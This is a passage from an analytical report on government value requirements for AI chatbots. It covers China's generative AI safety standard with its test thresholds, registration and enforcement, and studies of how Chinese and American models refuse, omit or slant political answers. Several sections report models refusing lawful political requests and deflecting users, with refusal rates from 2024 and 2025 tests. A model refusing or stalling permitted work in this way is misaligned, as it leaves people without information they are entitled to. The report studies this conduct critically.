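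An August 2026 ruling on social media feeds suggests a possible compromise. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on children's feeds and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a hostile account, notes that the ruling does protect decisions to block content. If courts applied this distinction to chatbots, they might protect a developer's decision to refuse certain requests but not its efforts to keep users talking.

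Iorio takes a similar middle position, that some of a developer's choices are expressive and others aren't. This seems more sensible than treating everything a model produces alike. California could then require reminders to take a break, but couldn't dictate the views a chatbot expresses on immigration. Lyons (2026) notes in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that even with this protection, courts can still punish output that the First Amendment doesn't cover.

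### Six legal systems and eight models

The most detailed comparison of state rules with company practice is *"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), published by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. It assesses laws and public policies on AI-generated content in six jurisdictions, covering political speech, hate speech, defamation, explicit content, copyright and measures that help people express themselves. Outside experts wrote the chapters on Brazil, China, India and South Korea. The United States scored highest for protecting speech, at 93.8 percent, followed by the EU (91.3), Brazil (85.8), South Korea (70.0), India (58.5) and China (12.0).

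The team also ranked eight models and their developers using 27 questions, which it answered itself and invited the companies to comment on. As part of the ranking, it gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as reproductive rights, colonialism and diversity policies at universities.

| Model | Developer | Overall score | Points for answering prompts (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
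| Grok 4 | xAI | 65.2% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 60.3% | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 58.6% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 58.4% | 14.6 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 57.9% | 15.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral AI | 45.8% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 31.5% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 21.9% | 8.5 |

The overall scores are a poor guide to what a user can get a model to write. Only 16 of the 66 points depend on the prompts, and the rest are for things like clear policies, openness and support for many languages. Mistral's model came sixth overall but tied for second on the prompts. DeepSeek's model did as well on the prompts as GPT-5 and better than Claude, despite the Chinese rules. Prompts about Chinese politics might have produced a different result. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

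Several findings bear on private censorship. No company meaningfully disclosed what training data it used, and most had vague rules on hate speech and disinformation. But refusals had become less common. In early 2024, when the same think tank tested chatbots for its first report, most refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. In 2025, every model except Alibaba's responded to at least 73 percent. Most models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case.

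### Company values, democratic limits and shared culture

The best reply to the critics is that private developers already choose values without any mandate. Even Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues attribute much of the difference in models' political answers to companies' design choices, because they think the training data probably differed little. The high refusal rates of early 2024 also show that companies can remove too much when no government requires them to uphold any values.

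This reply seriously weakens the argument from the right to information. A student who gets a slanted answer because of a company's policy is no better informed than one who gets it because of a ministry's. But she can put the same question to a competitor's model, whereas a national rule applies to all the lawful competitors at once. The reply is weaker against the argument from vagueness, because a company that writes its own policy doesn't have to guess how a regulator will read it. It has no force against the American constitutional argument, because the First Amendment restrains the government and, if Barthold is right, protects the company choices criticized in the reply.

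Defenders of value requirements can also point out that democracies restrict speech. South Korea applies its defamation laws strictly, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise the EU for broad hate speech rules and a poorly defined duty to control "systemic risk". Several European countries criminalise Holocaust denial, which prohibits a view of history, as China's ban on historical nihilism does.

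Pointing to Germany's law against Holocaust denial is a sound answer to anyone who thinks all speech rules are illegitimate, but Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already allows restrictions that pass its test. A law against denying one documented genocide is also far easier to follow than a ban on belittling the Chinese Communist Party's past, so the comparison doesn't excuse the vagueness of China's rule. It does show that critics who attack China's rule and ignore Germany's are inconsistent. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, was more consistent in 2011 when it said that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty.

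The last reply is that a state may protect a shared culture. Governments already pay for museums, teach national history and support minority languages. If most children learn about the world from models built abroad, a small country could reasonably worry that its own writers and history will disappear from the answers. Protecting them is a legitimate aim, which answers critics who think a government should have no interest in what information models contain. The Covenant also lists public morals as a ground for restricting speech, although the Human Rights Committee holds that a state may not base such a restriction on a single tradition.

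A government can usually protect a culture without forcing every model to express its values. It can digitise its archives, fund training data in its own languages and pay for a model trained on the national literature, while leaving other models alone. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues count support for cultural and linguistic diversity as a way of promoting free expression. Russia's offer of state support to approved models is closer to this approach than China's general duty is, but it will become less similar if the Russian government reserves much of the economy for those models.

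## Do the Chinese clauses bind? Tests, registration and penalties

Foreign reporters have mostly treated the core socialist values clause in China's 2023 Generative AI Measures as more than ritual. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, that officials were testing language models to ensure that they "embody core socialist values". *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, presents the controls as a defence of the Party's hold on power. It is still easy to read the clause as ritual, because the same values appear in so many Chinese laws, from the Civil Code to the rules on hot search lists. On that reading, drafters include the values because leaving them out would look disloyal, and companies can concentrate on the rules about data, labels and security.

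Article 4 of the 2023 Measures requires providers to uphold the values but sets no test, so it can't settle whether the clauses bind. Two technical documents supply the tests, and the CAC's published cases show what it punishes. Each reading is partly right. The tests in both documents check whether a chatbot avoids a list of content, much of it political, that the documents group under the values' name, but not whether it expresses the twelve values themselves.

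### From twelve values to 31 risks

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the first set of checks, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), on 29 February 2024. The document calls for providers to assess their own services when they register and to submit the assessment report. GB/T 45654, the national standard in force since November 2025, is based on this document and keeps nearly all of its figures.

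Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates the core socialist values, with eight risks. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination, the third five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and the fourth seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last group has two risks: grossly inaccurate answers, and answers that contain no gross error but don't help the user. These two matter only for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information or psychological counselling.

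The eight values risks are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism and social instability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. They closely follow the banned content that Article 4 lists alongside the values.

An assessor therefore looks for violations and gives no credit for patriotism. Suppose a chatbot is curt with everyone and advises a bored clerk to do as little work as possible and lie about it. Its answers conflict with friendliness, honesty and dedication to work, but they probably contain none of the eight risks, so they would pass.

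The list isn't always easier to apply than the values themselves. Pornography is easy to recognise, but it's less clear whether an answer about lead poisoning near a Chinese smelter would harm the national image. GB/T 45654 has each provider draw up its own procedures for recognising the 31 risks, so the provider is the first to judge the smelter answer, without knowing whether officials would agree.

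One rule outside the list comes closer to requiring approved opinions. Providers must use technical measures to bring answers in line with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" more closely. Under the standard's test methods, though, the assessor only checks that the provider's technical plans include measures for accuracy and reliability, and nobody has to measure how mainstream the answers are.

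### The thresholds

A provider checks its data first and the model's refusals last. The figures below come from the translation of GB/T 45654 that lists the State Administration for Market Regulation as an issuer.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of any size | No more than 5% illegal and unhealthy content |
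| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with 200 for each values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk | An update every week |
| Test question bank | 2,000 questions, with 50 for each values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk | An update every month |
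| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The rule on sources can exclude a lot of harmless text. If 6 percent of a sample from a foreign newspaper's website falls into the listed categories, the provider must exclude the whole site, including harmless pages such as football reports. A site at 4 percent is acceptable, but the provider still has to filter what it collects, because the combined training data must pass the stricter checks at 96 and 98 percent.

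The two refusal banks cover some of the same subjects. The questions a model must refuse cover the values and discrimination risks. The questions it must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. For example, a model should presumably refuse to write a leaflet calling for Tibetan independence but has to answer a question about Tibetan weddings.

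The standard's minimum sizes leave the provider a good deal of choice. The required keywords for values and discrimination add up to 2,500, so the provider picks the other 7,500. It also writes the questions, so two companies could meet every minimum with question banks of very different difficulty, and their scores would not be comparable.

### One provider's test

Suppose a provider builds a bank of 2,000 test questions, including the minimum of 50 for each of the eight values risks, or 400 in total. If it then draws 1,000 questions at random for the manual check, about 200 are likely to concern the values risks.

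The provider's staff read the 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 95 of them, 80 to values questions and 15 to other questions. The model scores 90.5 percent and passes. It passes despite giving banned answers to 80 of the 200 values questions, or 40 percent, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for any group of risks. If it made no other mistakes, the model could get half of the values questions wrong and still reach 90 percent.

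This is stricter than it sounds. The standard describes a bank of safety questions as a collection that can make the model produce risky output, so a model that fails 40 percent of them might rarely fail in ordinary use. The refusal test is also stricter on political content. Still, chance can decide whether a model near the limit passes. If a model would give 190 bad answers to the full bank, it will fail about one time in five when tested on a random half, because that half will contain more than 100 of them.

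Next, the provider runs its software check on another 1,000 questions. The software flags 88 answers, so the model passes with 91.2 percent. The model then refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 96 percent, which also passes. But it fails the test because it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it must not refuse, or 6 percent, which is three refusals too many.

Under GB/T 45654, a model has to achieve every expected result for its output before the assessor can mark that item as compliant, so good scores on some tests don't make up for a bad score on another. The provider can fine-tune the model to answer more questions about history and ethnic customs, but some of the new answers will contain a listed risk, and the model can give only five more bad answers and still pass the manual check. The provider may have to fine-tune and retest the model several times.

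### What changed after 2024

GB/T 45654 drops a clause in TC260-003 that required providers to check what users typed in every conversation, so as to guide the model toward "positive" content. That clause was the closest either document came to making a model express approved values. Without it, the standard relies even more heavily on the list of violations.

The newer text also no longer requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to choose a registered one, and it no longer bans training on information that China blocks. Neither change legalises much in practice. A blocked website full of political criticism would still fail the 5 percent test, though a blocked site about gardening might now be usable.

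Some of the numerical thresholds are formally less binding in GB/T 45654 than in the earlier TC260-003. TC260-003 made its list of risks a binding appendix and put the pass marks for data, answers and refusals in its main text. GB/T 45654 labels both the list and the test methods "for reference". Its main text keeps the 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent pass mark for answers, but the marks for training data and refusals appear only in the appendix on methods. Companies that need to register will probably use the numbers anyway.

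In other ways the checks have become more demanding. Test questions must now cover every language that the service supports, so a provider can no longer pass by training a model to be careful in Chinese and leaving its English answers alone. Models that run on phones need a regularly updated keyword list on the device. In 2024 a provider could report that it had used a different measure with the same effect, or that it had fallen short and had a plan, and could register a conclusion of "partially met". The 2025 methods describe each item only as compliant or non-compliant.

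Companies helped write both documents. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the drafters of the 2025 standard, along with a state cybersecurity centre and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' involvement may explain why the tests consist of counts and percentages that an engineer can work toward. But CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

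### From submission to approval

Before registering a general chatbot, a provider carries out the assessment and writes a report. If the company prepares the report itself, TC260-003 requires at least three responsible people to sign it: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the overall assessment, and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment. One person may sign in two of these roles. The signatures make it harder for managers to blame an engineer if the report is false.

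The provider then submits its documents through the local cyberspace office, and officials test the model themselves. According to the Financial Times report, the CAC required large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and start-ups such as Moonshot and 01.AI, to take part in this review. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises the report, describes officials asking each model a series of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. The officials also examined the training data and safety procedures.

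Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* retells an account of one such review by an employee of a company in Hangzhou. A special team from the CAC came to the office to test the model. The model failed, and the company wasn't clear why, so the staff compared notes with people at other firms. It passed on the second attempt, months later. This is one anonymous account from 2024, but a test that a model can fail fits badly with the algorithm rules, which describe registration as a notice that a company sends in after launch.

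Woo also describes a test before release, and *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, from Ben's Bites, repeats the figure of 2,000 questions from Woo's article. The number matches the minimum size of the test question bank in GB/T 45654. The standard does not require a provider to put all 2,000 questions to the model in one check, and only 400 of them have to concern the values risks. The rest can include questions about trade secrets and age discrimination, so "ideological" describes only part of the test.

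If the model passes, the CAC adds the service to a public list. The provider must then show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, so users and app stores can check them.

Companies that only connect to a registered model through an API have an easier route, registering the app with the local office instead of going through the national procedure. The CAC calls the national procedure "filing" and the local one "registration", and counts them separately.

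By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national procedure and 955 apps or functions the local one, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Announcement on registered generative AI services, September to October 2026"). The national figure was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. It reached 611 by 1 November 2025, according to gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), and roughly doubled over the next twelve months. The local figure tripled over the same period, from 306.

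The CAC approved 133 services in September and October 2026, or about three every working day. Officials who test each service must be relying heavily on software or on the providers' own reports. Only one of the 133 was a human-like interaction service, although the rules for such services had been in force since July. Foreign brands can also register. According to a November headline from Yicai (第一财经, 2026), Apple's generative AI service had completed the procedure for tablets and laptops.

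### Time and cost

According to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials in Beijing say they have cut the average time for registration to two months, and the city's cyberspace office gives companies one-on-one guidance. That average probably doesn't include the months a company spends preparing to submit, and companies elsewhere may wait longer. By late February 2026, companies in Beijing had registered 216 models, more than in any other city or province.

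None of these reports estimates the cost of compliance, but the standard's sample sizes suggest a minimum. For a text-only chatbot, staff have to check 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 possible refusals by hand. At two minutes each, that is about 187 hours, or a little under five weeks of work for one person, which any serious AI company can afford.

The larger costs, which are harder to count, include filtering the data, fine-tuning after a failed test, updating keywords every week, employing people to monitor the service and delaying a launch while competitors release new models. The standard also requires someone to review every piece of safety training data. According to Ben's Bites, specialist agencies now help companies to pass, which suggests that many companies would rather pay for experienced help than learn from failed tests.

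A small company can avoid much of this by fine-tuning a model that is already registered. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counted 201 registered models in the city, of which companies had developed 92 independently and fine-tuned 109 from models already on the register. The original developer has already done most of the political filtering, and companies that build on its model inherit the result. For example, a hospital group that fine-tunes a registered model on medical records still has to pass the tests, but it doesn't have to work out from scratch how the model should answer questions about the Cultural Revolution.

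### What officials punished in 2025 and 2026

Chinese authorities publish campaign totals and short lists of typical cases. Over three months in 2025, they removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). That figure covers content people had posted online, and officials can remove users' posts even when the company's chatbot fully complies with the rules.

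The CAC began a larger campaign in April 2026. The CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) ("First stage of the campaign against the misuse of AI applications") reports that by early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had removed over 6 million items of content and nine open-source datasets. This stage targeted unregistered models, weak filtering, missing labels and "data poisoning", which means planting bad material for models to learn from.

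These totals don't show how much of the campaign concerned values. A model with weak filtering might have produced pornography, separatist slogans or recipes for explosives, and the CAC doesn't break the figure down. It also doesn't explain what was wrong with the nine datasets. Though few, they matter because officials acted directly against training data, where a breach of the values would be hardest to see from outside.

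The CAC's notice on the second stage, published on 2 September, counts another 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. It describes typical cases, as does *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) ("Recent typical enforcement cases in cybersecurity and other fields"), which the CAC published two weeks later. The table sorts the main AI cases by the reason officials gave.

| Whom officials acted against | Reason | Result |
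|---|---|---|
| A company in Jiangsu with two chatbot websites | No safety assessment | Warning, order to correct, action against the staff responsible |
| A company in Sichuan with a chatbot inside WeChat | No labels on AI content, no proper safety assessment | Chatbot taken offline |
| Several platforms for AI characters | Pornographic content, harm to minors | Warnings, fines, removal or closure for those that refused to correct it |
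| Social media accounts with fake disasters and rescues | False information | Action against the accounts |
| Social media accounts with face swaps and cloned voices | Impersonation for profit | Action against the accounts |
| Social media accounts with AI versions of classic novels | Distorted characters, vulgar plots | Action against the accounts |

None of these cases is openly based on the duty to uphold the core socialist values. The Jiangsu company ran a relay service that connected users to several companies' models. The CAC cited the 2023 Measures against it, but for skipping the assessment. It is unsurprising that the company was not fined, because the 2023 Measures set no fines of their own. The new fines for human-like services don't apply to a plain question-and-answer site.

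The videos based on classic novels come closest to a case about values. People had used AI to rewrite *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, overturning the characters of well-known heroes and inventing lurid plots to attract viewers. The CAC objected to what the videos did to the national classics. They were clearly not fraud, and the CAC didn't accuse their makers of pornography. But it acted against the people who posted the videos, not the providers of the AI tools, and it didn't mention the twelve values.

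The CAC reported giving the large chatbot companies instructions but reported no penalties against them. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) ("Regulator urges Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and other models to make corrections") reports that officials urged the companies behind four leading chatbots to check themselves for content harmful to minors. In its own notice, the CAC adds that these companies were strictly vetting their raw training data. An official could also use this kind of private supervision to bring up a chatbot's political answer without leaving a public record.

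Police handle a different group of cases. Liang and Hao (梁秋坪, 郝萍, 2026) report on a November announcement of ten of them in *公安部网安局公布10起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* ("Police publish ten cases of using AI tools to make and spread rumours"). We can learn about the risks of posting a fake earthquake video from these cases, but very little about a provider's duty to uphold harmony or patriotism.

The CAC's lists describe administrative penalties, and no Chinese court is publicly known to have decided what Article 4 requires of a chatbot's answers. A court would have to explain whether the duty goes beyond the list of banned content. Officials can leave that question unanswered as long as companies make the corrections officials ask for.

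### How much of the clause binds

The strongest argument for the ritual reading is that replacing the words "core socialist values" in the standard with a heading such as "prohibited content" would leave the eight risks, question banks and pass marks unchanged. Providers' engineers would have the same work to do, and the published penalties would be the same. The twelve values therefore seem to add little to what the standard measures.

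The lack of penalties is weaker evidence than it looks that the clauses don't bind. If officials test a chatbot's politics before launch, they should rarely need to punish it for politics afterwards. A record of which models failed registration, and why, would help, but the CAC's notices count only the services that succeeded.

An official who punishes the Jiangsu company for skipping the assessment is also indirectly enforcing the rules on values, because the assessment is where a provider has to show that its model avoids the values risks. A company therefore can't escape the political tests by staying off the register. Not every registration case is political, though, since the same assessment also covers copyright and discrimination.

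The Hangzhou company's unexplained failure also supports the stronger reading. If officials had applied only the published thresholds, they could have given the company a score and a list of bad answers. Perhaps they were applying a broader idea of what upholds the values, as a general duty allows. Or they may have been badly organised, or unwilling to reveal their questions to a company that would then train on them. One account isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the process may have become clearer since the national standard appeared.

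On balance, the duty to avoid the listed content binds quite tightly for any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The duty to promote the twelve values hardly binds in the tests, and the standard dropped its nearest equivalent in 2025. Officials' power to object to a lawful answer that shows the wrong attitude falls between the two, and providers have good reason to fear it whether or not officials often use it.

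Officials have also made compliance easier without changing what models may say. Beijing's guidance, the local route for apps and the use of already registered models all save companies time. Semafor reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much because they worry that China will fall into the second tier in AI. But the list of forbidden subjects still has the same 31 risks as in 2024, and the April 2026 campaign began by looking for companies that had never registered.

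## Do value requirements change what models say?

Researchers can't observe how Chinese companies tune their models to pass the registration tests, so they question the finished models. Since 2023, several teams have asked Chinese and foreign models the same political questions, and the answers differ a great deal on Chinese politics. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from value requirements. These studies offer much less evidence on Russia and the United States.

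Suppose a user asks about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison. A chatbot can refuse to discuss him, leave out the prize, get facts about his life wrong, or promote the official view that he was a criminal. Refusals are fairly easy to count. Omissions are harder to find because a reader has to know what is missing. Deciding whether an answer promotes a view takes judgement.

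### Refusals

The clearest count of refusals is in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. In 2023 and 2025, they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They tested every model in simplified Chinese, and all except Baidu's Ernie Bot in English too.

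When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. Pan and Xu counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I do not know" as refusals, so some of these refusals may reflect a lack of information. Posts about a protest, for example, may be missing from a model's training data because censors deleted them from the Chinese internet.

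A Chinese model might also refuse often because its developer made it cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled for this by changing only the place in a request. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

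| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, Moonshot's model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, Kimi declined and directed the user to official channels.

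The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people (60 percent) than when it only expressed an opinion (33 percent). Even when requests supported the government, the models refused 54 percent of those to organise people, but only 24 percent of those to express approval. This pattern makes more sense if the companies want to avoid anything that could gather a crowd than if they mainly want to promote patriotism. That explanation also fits the 2023 Generative AI Measures, which single out services with a "capacity for social mobilization" for assessment.

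The evidence is much less clear for questions that aren't about China. Liu and colleagues also compared how models responded to harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and to harmful requests unrelated to politics. The Chinese models seemed more cautious about politics in particular, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two American models. This fits the test by The Future of Free Speech, in which DeepSeek's model did as well as GPT-5 on subjects such as reproductive rights.

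Counting refusals can also miss much of the effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models often deflected instead of refusing, for instance by recommending official channels or hedging until the answer was of little use. Deflections made up 23 percent of the models' political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

### Missing and false information

Even when the Chinese models answered, their answers were shorter on average than those of the American models. Pan and Xu also checked whether answers in Chinese contained the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's answers failed completely about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only about 8 percent of the time, so error rates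 differ less consistently between Chinese and American models than refusal rates do.

One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be an ordinary hallucination, since language models invent biographies of people they have little information about. Another answer, about internet censorship in China, left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet lawfully to create a "clean space". Lack of information is a less convincing explanation for that answer.

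In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models leave things out when they describe images. They work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for the study. They showed about 200 images to four Chinese models, as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the images concerned 12 sensitive topics, and the rest were controls that should not prompt censorship. They asked each model to describe each image and explain its likely meaning in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times.

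For pictures connected with the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the Chinese models consistently avoided words such as "crackdown", "reform" and even "Beijing", which the two American models used more often. Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie were among the least likely to mention the crackdown or the protesters' demands, and among the most likely to mention a need to be careful or follow content guidelines.

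An omission doesn't prove political censorship, though. ChatGPT described Hu Jintao, the former Chinese president, only as a man in formal clothes, which Ryan and colleagues think was probably due to OpenAI's privacy rules. They also couldn't tell whether DeepSeek's image model was censoring its answers or was just too small to recognise the images. The test may also have encouraged cautious answers, because the researchers told each model its name and developer before asking about the picture.

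### Official views

The models sometimes responded to the same pictures with open support for the Chinese government. When Ernie was shown a London protest by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and asked about it in English, it mentioned the government's persecution of the group. In simplified Chinese, it called the group a danger to the public and told the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults". When Qwen was shown a march in support of the Dalai Lama, its English answer discussed the struggle for Tibetan autonomy and human rights. In traditional Chinese, it described the picture briefly and then mostly affirmed that China's territory is inviolable.

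The US government has tried to measure this kind of promotion. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models. The problem sounds smaller in percentages. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers to one set of questions. NIST is also not a disinterested judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates".

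NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a downloadable model that Moonshot released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures measure agreement, although NIST presents them as a measure of censorship, so a model that refused every question would presumably score zero. They aren't comparable with the earlier figures for DeepSeek because the evaluators had expanded their question set.

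In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they then asked the same model to rate how favourable its description was on a five-point scale. Asking for descriptions avoids leading questions and is close to how people use chatbots, since a student is more likely to ask who someone was than whether a model supports the Party. The weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions.

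American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's favoured figures associated with central planning, while Alibaba's favoured those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese customers and Alibaba at foreign ones. Both companies work under the same law, so it can't explain the difference between their models.

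These studies mostly measure agreement with the Party on subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen. Like the tests in GB/T 45654, they don't check whether a model encourages honesty, friendliness or dedication to work, so they can't show whether the twelve core socialist values as a whole affect its answers.

### Law, data, caution and filters

A Chinese model may refuse a question because its developer tuned it to satisfy the law. It may also refuse because it was trained on text from a censored internet full of state media, or because its developer avoids politics more than the rules require. Or a filter on the company's servers may block a reply that the model would otherwise give. These causes overlap, because a company may clean its data or install a filter to comply with the law.

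The effect of filters is the easiest to isolate, because other companies can run a downloadable model without the developer's filter. Ryan and colleagues tested the same Qwen and GLM models (GLM comes from the Chinese company Zhipu) on the developers' own international services and on American hosts.

| Model and host | Sensitive images that the model answered questions about |
|---|---|
| Qwen on Alibaba's service | Fewer than 30% |
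| Qwen on an American host | 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese, 65% in traditional Chinese |
| GLM on Zhipu's service | None on two topics, fewer than 30% on five others |
| GLM on an American host | Nearly all |

The filters therefore account for nearly all of GLM's refusals and most of Qwen's. Alibaba's service returned error messages about "inappropriate content" in either the question or the answer. It also blocked some of the control pictures, which included Black Lives Matter demonstrations and an Indian farmers' protest, so the filter is apparently sensitive to protest in general. On the American host, Qwen answered questions about every control picture.

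With the filter removed, Qwen still refused a fifth of the sensitive prompts in simplified Chinese, almost always with a generated reply rather than an error message. GLM stopped refusing but still left out sensitive details. Developers must have built this behavior into the models through training data or fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 also combines filters with censorship in the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite answers, and *R1dacted* (2025) documents censorship in the version that anyone can download.

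Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on training data in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

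The team then ran an experiment with Meta's Llama 2, whose training data had included little Chinese text. They continued pre-training separate versions of the model on articles scripted by the state, on other state-controlled news, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The researchers also asked versions trained on 64,000 examples, in Chinese, whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

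This experiment shows that state media can make a model promote official views even without a rule about what the model says. American chatbots offer some evidence that this happens in practice. Waight and colleagues asked them about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and had a language model judge which answer was more favourable to China. It chose the Chinese-language answer 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Human judges reached a similar result for GPT-3.5. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time, as expected by chance. The researchers don't know what Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models on, but the models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, so their training data probably included such text.

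Training data explains the favourable tone better than it explains the refusals. OpenAI's training data apparently included plenty of Chinese state media, yet its models almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones in both English and Chinese. If Chinese text alone caused the refusals, switching to English should have removed most of the gap, but language made much less difference than the developer's country did. This test is imperfect because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another, and a Chinese developer may also choose different English texts for training.

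The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about top leaders or regulations. Weak technology or a general difference between Chinese and foreign customers should have affected the answers to those questions too. The law and the company's own caution are therefore the most likely reasons for many of the refusals.

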